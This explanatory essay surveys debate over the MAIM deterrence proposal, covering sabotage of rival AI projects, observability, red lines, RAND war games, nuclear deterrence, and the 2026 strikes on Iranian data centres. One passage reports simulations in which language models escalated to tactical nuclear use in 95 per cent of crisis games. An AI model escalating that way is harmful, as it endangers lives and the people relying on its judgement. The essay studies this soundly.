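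In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They see cooperation, and perhaps "carefully crafted deterrence measures", as better options. They represent the case for racing as a game between two states. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

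A believable threat of sabotage could change this game. If it reduced the lone racer's payoff below 3, a state that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. If the ability to sabotage also raised the payoff of the state that held back from 0 to above 2, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced. Most of the critics' objections amount to doubts that real sabotage could do either.

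### Whether rivals could see the danger coming

A state that means to sabotage a project just before it becomes dangerous has to know roughly when that is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four problems with finding out. First, chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less infrastructure than leading American models needed, and senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. Second, progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report and governments to discuss. Third, the work is spread over many companies and sites, and at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models. Fourth, spying to monitor a project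 looks much like spying to copy it, so monitoring can raise tension.

Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was about to pull ahead in AI, or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Each side would also know that the other could wrongly conclude it was about to pull ahead, which would give both a reason to strike early.

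Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. In their view, states that cannot see what a rival is building would be tempted to attack on suspicion even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This argument is consistent with the bargaining models, but it doesn't show that MAIM would make mistakes rarer. A government that has prepared sabotage plans and announced when it will use them may act on a false alarm that it would otherwise have debated for weeks.

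Inspections would reduce mistakes, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular. A state can't make the threat unless it can detect when the rival has crossed the line, and detecting that requires the access that the threat is meant to win. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things that have nothing to do with dangerous AI. According to the essay, this would be unprecedented, and governments have good reason to resist such blackmail.

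Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with each state's own spies and develop into a system of agreed verification. This is plausible if the spying is already good, but one side's may be better than the other's. Delaney thinks the United States probably cannot stop China from following technical work inside American AI projects, though he considers the effects of an unprecedented technology much harder to predict than its development is to track. Arnold's AI Frontiers essay suggests that Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although the models they publish reveal some of their progress. China might therefore know when to carry out its threat, while the United States would have to guess.

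### Where the line would be

The MIRI essay tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which the threatening state would act. A rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, such as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

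According to the essay, this line comes too late, because a recursion might finish before anyone could respond. It is also hard to tell when a state has crossed it, because a company can automate a little more of its research every month without any single step seeming worth a war. Writers on deterrence call this tactic salami slicing. Other states also can't easily forbid only the dangerous skills, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers often can't predict how good a model will be, and they can improve it further after training by giving it new tools.

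Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If it happened faster, inspections could help states enforce earlier lines. They also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce vague words like "reasonable". If all other communication fails, they argue, the rival will learn from the first mild attacks that it has gone too far.

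The comparison with the power grid has two weaknesses. Everyone would recognise a national blackout, but a company that gradually hands over its research to AI may never do anything so obvious. It is also impossible to know whether the nuclear threat has kept the grid up. Still, vague threats can restrain a state to some extent. Delaney points out that Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would.

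A vague threat is hard to comply with, even for a willing target. A government that wanted to avoid sabotage would have to guess how much research to give up, and if it feared losing the race, it would be tempted to give up too little.

The MIRI essay would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, and a state that stopped there would be far from superintelligence. Drawing the line there would also delay many harmless and useful kinds of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, had already argued in *Time* in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. His threat would enforce a rule that many states had agreed in advance, whereas under MAIM each state could decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

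### Whether losing the project is punishment enough

Most of the sabotage in the proposal works by denial, since the rival loses only its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that this gives the rival little reason to stop, because it loses the project whether it halts or carries on and is attacked.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bid for superintelligence costs 1 and that success is worth 20. If sabotage is the only penalty, the bid is worth making whenever its chance of escaping sabotage is above 5 per cent, so the saboteurs would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it. If every bid they stopped also brought retaliation that did 10 worth of damage to ports or power stations, they would need to succeed only about 63 per cent of the time.

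This is roughly why the MIRI essay predicts that MAIM will drift from denial to punishment, which is more likely to start a wider war. The essay argues that sabotage is unlikely to come close to certain success. If an attacker corrupts a training run, engineers can go back to the last sound copy of the model. Malicious code would have trouble reaching every chip, because different organisations run different machines and can switch them off once they notice something wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. In two series of war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had yet to see any sabotage or strike stop AI development altogether. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game may be more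 willing to absorb an attack than a real government.

Hendrycks and Khoja also lower the standard for success in their reply. They argue that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival continues its project. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection. If the threats applied mainly to the riskiest methods, the rival might choose safer ones. And a rival that protected its project, refused inspections and ignored mild attacks would have confirmed its hostile intentions, so other states could justifiably consider harsher measures.

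The last of these claims is difficult to apply because a refusal to admit inspectors can be hard to interpret. A state might protect its data centres because it plans to dominate the world, but it might also do so to keep out thieves or because someone has threatened to attack them. If rivals treat all protection as proof of aggression, they will sometimes escalate against a state that was only defending itself.

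A delay can be valuable if the race is close. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay could have removed the American lead. The commenter who defended MAIM under their article regarded stealing a rival's model weights as a form of sabotage because it also narrows the gap. But once the trailing state catches up, the former leader has just as much reason to sabotage it. The two could keep slowing each other down without either agreeing to stop, much as in the war games.

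### Threats between nuclear powers

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, restates the objection that the threat is not believable. According to this objection, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and intelligence about the other side's progress would not be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

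Part of this disagreement is about how many sites an attacker would have to hit. Supporters of MAIM have in mind the few very large data centres that can train the most advanced models, while Mazarr counts the wider industry. Mazarr's number is closer to right if a company can move its work to other sites after an attack, but an attacker would need to hit far fewer if only a handful of sites have enough linked chips.

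A threat of sabotage is also less credible if the target can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering whether to disable an American data centre would have to take that into account, and they might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be riskier than a cyberattack because, Delaney adds, China apparently cannot launch a long-range conventional strike that the United States would know was not nuclear. A leading state could exploit these fears by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. The commenter who defended MAIM called this "effective hardening" and accepted that it was a plausible, though destabilising, way to defeat the arrangement.

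Mazarr thinks the threat could even speed up the race. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so the safest course could be to finish quickly. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War stable under MAD, which was that neither side could gain by striking first because the other's weapons would survive. MAIM instead depends on each side being able to strike first, so each has to leave its research exposed to attack.

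Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD, and say that critics read too much into a comparison meant as a teaching aid. MAIM relies on disrupting a project rather than on retaliation, so it does not need weapons that survive a first strike. Nor does it need attribution, since a state may hesitate to start a project it expects to be sabotaged, even if it would never learn who was responsible. They expect governments to be willing to carry out such sabotage. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and ideas about acceptable behaviour change, as they did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. The closest precedent they cite is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

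Iran, though, was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons, so its case is little evidence of what China would dare to do to an American data centre. The point about attribution holds for brute force, because sabotage ruins a training run no matter who did it. It is less convincing for coercion, because engineers who find a failed run and no message do not know what to stop doing, and may not know that anyone wants them to stop.

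Critics and defenders of the proposal also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance, that the sabotage would be self-defence, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. Existing law on the use of force gives them little support, and they concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. In Schelling's terms, a threat of sabotage is coercive even if it is justified.

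### Proving a capability that depends on secrecy

Unlike missiles, cyber capabilities are hard to display without making them easier to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want states' readiness to sabotage AI projects to be common knowledge, meaning that every state knows about it and knows that the others know. Yet they measure that readiness partly in zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered and so have not fixed. If a state reveals the flaw it plans to use, its rival will fix it. If the state merely claims to have one, the rival learns very little, because a state with nothing could make the same claim. Lonergan considers this kind of signalling especially hard for military AI, because opacity and the incentive to keep secrets discourage states from showing what they have.

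A state can use up one flaw in a small attack to show that it has others. Suppose that each flaw independently has an even chance of still working on the day the state needs it. A state that knows of five has a 97 per cent chance that at least one will work, and if it gives one away, it still has a 94 per cent chance. A state that knows of only one would go from 50 per cent to zero. Because a state with no other flaws in reserve would lose much more by making the demonstration, a rival has some reason to believe it.

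One act of sabotage does not prove that a state can carry out more. A state that knows of only one flaw in its rival's systems may use it anyway if it thinks the rival will give in. The rival may also respond by checking all its systems and finding any other flaws the state was relying on. Because developers keep changing their software, a capability demonstrated in peacetime may be gone by the next crisis, so the state would have to repeat the demonstration periodically. Each demonstration risks retaliation, because it works as a signal only if the rival can tell who was responsible.

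A more convincing threat would also give the rival more reason to protect its systems, which would make it harder to keep both sides vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja count the expense of protection as a benefit because it takes money away from research. But they also want states to avoid heavy protection, which makes the next threat harder to carry out and looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.

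Coercing states could rely instead on weaknesses that a target cannot fix quickly, such as its dependence on foreign chips or the exposure of a large building to missiles. These are easy to demonstrate. However, a rival may not believe anyone would fire missiles at a nuclear power, whereas it might well believe in a cyberattack if it saw the evidence. Delaney mentions an easier option. China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and even if the claim was false, the United States might hesitate to use that model for military work. This avoids the usual difficulty of providing evidence, because the United States would have to prove that the code was absent. But the claim would give the United States a reason to distrust the model without assuring it that the interference would end if it complied.

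Secrecy also makes it hard to communicate an attack's limits. Security staff who find an intruder's code in a data centre cannot easily tell whether it is meant to watch, to spoil one training run or to shut down everything at the start of a war. The data centre may also serve banks or the armed forces. Delaney expects that an attack on AI infrastructure could look more escalatory than the attacker intended for this reason. Publishing the ladder in advance would help somewhat, provided the target believed the attacker would stay on the step it had announced.

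### Governments and alternatives in 2026

No government seems to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM by name. American policy has moved in the opposite direction from its recommendation. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion article, quotes President Trump in September 2026 as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down. It also cites his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the White House's AI coordinator justified by saying that the United States must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order in November 2025 compared the urgency of the task to that of the Manhattan Project. If the prediction behind MAIM is right, such statements make sabotage by rivals more likely.

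Rivals may not take such talk as a bid for dominance. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. The MIRI essay had already asked why states were not yet threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects, beyond imposing export controls. Supporters of MAIM can answer that no project had come close enough to superintelligence, or that the sabotage is secret. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the prediction hard to disprove.

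The main revision by an original author appears to be Hendrycks and Khoja's reply of September 2025, which presents MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can move to a system with better verification. RAND researchers have since developed alternatives. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather as much intelligence on those projects as possible, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Most importantly, they would hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand attack.

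Both alternatives would protect what MAIM would leave exposed, and both depend heavily on how fast superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small and uneven advances, none of which would give one state sudden control over the others. If he is right, the case for preventive sabotage is weak. If one state did make a sudden leap, a rival with well-defended data centres would have safer research of its own but could not stop the leader by defending them. A promise not to attack would also be hardest to keep then. Mazarr partly recognises this when he says that promises alone would not remove the mistrust.

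Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and have advised the American government, take a position between the two camps. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict that a deadly AI accident will push the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a halt directly, because a treaty would need the Senate's approval. They want the United States to have tools ready to enforce such a deal, and say that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist. When Shapira asked whether the country should get bombs ready in case some data centres went rogue, Jeremie Harris said that "certain things don't have to be said" and disagreed with Yudkowsky's practice of openly saying that it should.

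## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme, and how could the rival prevent it?

MAIM rests on a prediction that states will attack a rival they believe is close to superintelligence. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of the range and work by RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

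### What leaders would weigh

In the RAND essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about where the danger lies. One contributor, Karl Mueller of RAND, points out that the AI race will cause a war that would not otherwise occur only if AI gives leaders a motive for using force and those leaders then decide that force is worth the risk. Much of the discussion has been about the motive.

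In the naval-drone example, the decision whether to attack depended on how large and how sudden the shift in power would be, how likely an attack was to prevent it, and what the attacker would lose by attacking. All of these are harder to estimate for AI. Enthusiasts have claimed that AGI could bring weapons nobody can defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A leader who believed all this would see a rival's success as a threat to their own state's survival.

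The shift might still be slow. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, with nobody sure how long a lead will last, and think this makes drastic action less attractive. That seems right when the doubt is about whether a lead matters, but doubt about whether a rival has a hidden programme can make drastic action more attractive, as it did in the model of secret weapons-building.

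Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take a large attack, and the attacker could not stay anonymous. Sabotage or a cyberattack would be cheaper and easier to deny, but would probably achieve less. A state that is behind also has alternatives to attacking. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what it could, and try to put the technology to use faster than the United States. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

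Views differ on when an attack is most likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous, because it leads developers to neglect safety and because a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless may feel it has to strike first. A faster race would shorten the period of doubt, but it would also make the shift in power more abrupt, which is what made war worthwhile in the naval-drone example. Mueller, citing Burdette and his RAND colleague Hiwot Demelash, notes that the first state to reach AGI might also attack to keep its lead.

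Together, these arguments suggest that leaders are most tempted to attack when they believe that a rival is near a decisive leap, that an attack can still prevent it, and that the rival will not be able to prove who attacked.

Root (2026) uses game theory to reach a more pessimistic result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper begins with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's race between two states. The American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repetition often helps cooperation in such games because a player can punish a cheat in the next round, but it does not help here. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes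 dangers that build up for both countries, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to other users.

The model's results apply if sabotage leaves the attacker better off. Whether it would do so against a nuclear-armed country is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about preventive attacks comes from different answers to it.

### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe

James Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. He starts from Schelling's observation that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The much larger American arsenal has given Washington no noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons. Even a country that AGI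 had made far richer would be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival safely.

To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons or to defend itself almost perfectly against them. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, and hit them all at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the state could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. A real plan would have some redundancy, but Fearon argues that no one could reliably estimate its chances. The rival could also add decoys, or disconnect its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

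Defence would be even harder. The rival could overwhelm missile defences with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or use weapons that those defences cannot stop. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state has much less reason to attack a rival's AI programme, because it could survive the rival's success. The rival's nuclear weapons are a further reason not to attack. Fearon also warns against arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. Anyone who accepted that premise would have to conclude that every state should immediately destroy all AI research, including its own.

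He accepts that AI could affect nuclear deterrence. Better means of finding missiles could make a first strike somewhat more promising, and states would respond with new weapons and more dangerous deployments. Even then, he thinks a planned attack is unlikely and that a greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

States without nuclear weapons lack this protection. Fearon expects AI to help armed forces take territory from them, and perhaps territory of marginal importance from nuclear powers. A government that fears a neighbour's autonomous drones could therefore have a sound reason to attack the factories that make them, and would risk less by attacking if the neighbour has no nuclear weapons.

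Mueller's objection also applies to nuclear powers. Even if Fearon is right that AGI won't make their nuclear weapons useless, their leaders may believe that it will and act on that belief. Deterrence could then fail over a capability that never existed. The two positions are compatible, since Fearon mainly describes what the technology could do and Mueller describes how governments might respond to it. Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. This advice is difficult for the American government to follow, because AI companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate and are much more prominent in the discussion than the government is.

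### What war games can show

No state has openly attacked another to keep it from reaching AGI, so researchers use games to study how people might make the decision. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether the United States or China would attack the other's AI industry to secure a lead or avoid losing. The possible attacks include cyberattacks, military force and other measures outside normal peacetime statecraft. RAND wants to learn when competitors turn to these measures, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. It describes its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, which are too preliminary to support a forecast.

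Other games provide some evidence that beliefs about the AI race affect how aggressively governments respond to it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and other participants in the race. According to the game's developers, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying radically powerful AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game that asked participants how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. That is worrying because those procedures give officials time to discover that an alarm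 is false.

These results do not show how often real governments would attack. Players know that nobody will die, and listing sabotage as an available move makes them more likely to try it. The samples are also small. If players attacked in three out of ten games, sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The reasons players give for attacking are therefore more useful than the number of attacks.

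Researchers can run many more games with language models than with people, but then it is unclear whose behaviour they are studying. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, discuss experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three leading models played each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the models may be a poor guide to how governments behave. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and conclude that the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

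### Protection and retaliation

A state that fears an attack on its AI programme can protect the programme, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the potential attacker. This is Mueller's classification, adapted from older work on deterrence.

A state can protect its AI programme by intercepting attacks, hiding important sites, strengthening buildings and software, and keeping spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries. This protection does not depend on the attacker believing a threat or a promise. However, the state has to pay for it in advance, security measures slow the state's own research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed.

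Protection also deters poorly if the attacker loses very little by failing. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 from success and loses 0.05 on each attempt. An attempt is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of success. This is a realistic problem for cyberattacks, but much less so for missile strikes, which are expensive and invite retaliation.

Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, especially for a country that already has powerful armed forces. But a threat to destroy one data centre for each one lost might not deter an attack, because a state that is losing the race may welcome an exchange that sets the leader back further. The defender would have to threaten something beyond the attacker's AI industry, and the more severe that threat, the less credible it is as a response to a small attack. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large bombardment of either country's AI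 industry, but they are unlikely to deter sabotage that ruins a few weeks of work.

A government can make a smaller threat more believable by committing itself publicly or drawing a red line. It can also put data centres near cities, which makes an attack seem more likely to lead to escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead recommend putting them away from cities. A site near a city would deter an attack by endangering civilians, so it could not also limit the harm if deterrence failed.

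Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acted as government policymakers in a scenario in which China exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack quickly enough to decide on a response. If real officials had the same difficulty, an attacker could reasonably hope to escape punishment, or at least delay it.

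### Assurances a rival could check

Deterrence can fail even when an attack looks dangerous, because leaders compare the risks of attacking with what they expect from peace. Mueller cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI permanently might feel similarly desperate, and a harsher American threat would not make losing more acceptable to them.

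Patell and Guest therefore examine how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. To fear such a threat, a rival would have to believe that AI can give one state overwhelming power, that the United States is about to get such AI, and that Washington would then use it to destroy or subjugate its rivals. The less certain the rival is of the first two points, the less reassurance it needs about the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it will attack if it puts the chance that all three are true above 5 per cent. If it is certain of the first two, the United States has to convince it that the chance of hostile intent is below 5 per cent. If it thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the first two are both true, bringing the chance of hostile intent below 25 per cent is enough.

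Even that may be difficult. How a state behaves now is weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power. A hostile government could behave well until it had the advantage, and a peaceful one could change its mind or lose an election. A cost that looks large today could also seem trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

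Patell and Guest's proposals range from diplomacy to technical limits on AI systems and changes in how the government would control them. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its rivals. Rivals could check some of these much more easily than others:

| Possible assurance | What a rival could check | What would remain uncertain |
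|---|---|---|
| Public promise to respect other states' sovereignty | The wording | Whether a later government would keep it |
| Respect for sovereignty in a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave | The text, if the developer publishes it | Whether the armed forces use that model or a retrained version |
| Hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities | The design and installed chips, if inspectors had access | Whether other chips exist elsewhere |
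| Legal limits on who can use powerful AI or start a war | Laws, votes and some appointments | Secret rules, and obedience to the law in a crisis |

The promises that are easiest to check are also the easiest to break. Hardware limits could constrain a government more firmly, but to prove that they work, the government might have to let a rival examine the computers its military advantage depends on. Patell and Guest describe some other mechanisms, including escrow arrangements and automatic degradation, as particularly speculative, partly because they need technology that does not yet exist.

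Assurances can also fail because the rival misreads them. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A change to an AI system would be even less visible than the movement of forces.

Still, an assurance can work without removing all doubt or lasting for ever. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years may need only enough confidence to wait. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides behave well. If so, an ongoing exchange of technology would work better than a single large concession.

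### Combining the options

Some of these measures undermine one another. Hiding a computing centre makes it harder to attack, but also makes it harder for the state to show that it is not training a dangerous system there. Openness might reassure a rival but also help it choose targets. Preparing to retaliate requires weapons that could also be used to attack first. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another feel less safe.

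Some kinds of protection are more alarming than others. Mueller notes that most measures to protect AI infrastructure add little offensive power, and he considers better ways of identifying attackers clearly desirable. Backup power and copies of important data would threaten nobody. Under MAIM, however, rivals may see heavy protection, such as a secret underground centre, as a bid for dominance.

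The Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller would make preventive force less necessary. Besides making the AI industry more resilient, the United States would develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as they evolved. It would aim to avoid disaster whoever was ahead and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

The naval-drone example shows why this strategy could reduce the temptation to attack. If countermeasures kept the coercer's later chance of winning above 50 per cent, when it would otherwise be 35 per cent, the best available peace over five years would be worth more than war, before counting the cost of the countermeasures. But they would have to be ready in time, and a rival might see some of them as preparations for an attack. The strategy would also need the cooperation of private companies, which own most of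 the American AI industry and may not want to pay for spare capacity unless they think an attack is likely.

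## Strikes on Iran's computing centres and drone production in 2026

The United States and Israel began a surprise air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, eight months after the twelve-day war of June 2025. Their opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Both governments described the war as pre-emptive self-defence and cited Iran's nuclear programme and ballistic missiles.

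In response, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. On 1 March a drone undetected by air defences killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. According to an unpublished US Army report described in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), Iran's attacks in those first hours were the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War.

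No attempt to end the war has lasted. In late March Iran rejected a list of 15 American demands. In April the three countries agreed to a two-week pause, and in May American and Iranian negotiators reached a tentative deal to extend the ceasefire by 60 days, according to East Idaho News' *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Peace deal in tatters after Iran hits Bahrain, Kuwait over US strikes* (2026) reported that by 28 June Iran was again firing drones and missiles at Bahrain and Kuwait in reply to American airstrikes.

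A later lull of about two months ended in November. Ynet's *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026) reported limited American strikes on Iranian air defences, and WXXI News' *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain* (2026) reported three Iranian attacks on American targets in Bahrain within five days. The US Navy has meanwhile blockaded Iran's ports. On 1 December President Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. Three days later, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, called Tehran's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and Trump said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense".

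### The strike on Bank Sepah

In the early hours of 11 March a missile hit a building on Haghani Street in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, one of Iran's largest state-owned banks. Iran's military headquarters called the building a bank branch, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), while the semi-official Mehr news agency called it an administrative building, according to Kiprinform's *Iran warns it may target U.S.- and Israel-linked banks* (2026).

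Outlets outside Iran described the target as a computing facility. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026), from an opposition broadcaster in London, said the strike had destroyed the building. The Jerusalem Post said it had learned that the target was the bank's data centre. Neither outlet is neutral, but Shafaq News' *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that the branch was full of employees. His claim fits their version rather well, because a data centre might well have a night shift, while an ordinary branch would be empty at that hour.

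The argument that the data centre had a military use rests on the bank's customers. Sepah pays most of the salaries of Iran's armed forces and of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the separate force that answers to the supreme leader. Iran International reported that the bank was processing military salaries when the missile struck. Long before the strike, the US Treasury called Sepah "the financial linchpin of Iran's missile procurement network", as NTI's *Bank Sepah* records. But neither IranWire's coverage nor w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) includes an American or Israeli explanation of the strike. Nothing in these accounts connects the building with AI. The strike is relevant here because it hit a computing centre and because its effect is so hard to measure.

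On the day of the strike, The Jerusalem Post expected the damage to stop Sepah paying salaries for a time. But the bank's online services had already begun to fail at about 2 a.m. the day before, the newspaper reported, citing an Iranian news agency. Services at Bank Melli, another state bank, had also begun to fail. Outside observers suspected a cyberattack, while Iranian media blamed a "system switch". IranWire doubted that the missile had much to do with the wider outages, since damage at one site would not normally stop a whole banking network. Because the failures began before the strike, Sepah's website being down on 11 March is not evidence that the missile disabled it.

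In June 2025 a cyberattack disabled Sepah's main data centre, probably reaching more of the bank's data than the later missile strike did, without damaging a building. Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* quotes an engineer at the bank's software supplier, who found that the backup site was down too. An intruder in a bank's network may be able to reach every connected copy of its data, including copies outside the building that a missile would destroy.

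### The strike on Sharif University

Early on 6 April an airstrike hit the Information and Communication Technology Center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, Iran's leading engineering school. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) cited Iranian state media reports of damage to the data centre, laboratories and mosque, and added that the data centre supported Iran's AI platform. *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, published by the Shia news agency Shafaqna, called the centre the core of that platform and the main hub for the country's AI services. The government had unveiled the platform in early 2025.

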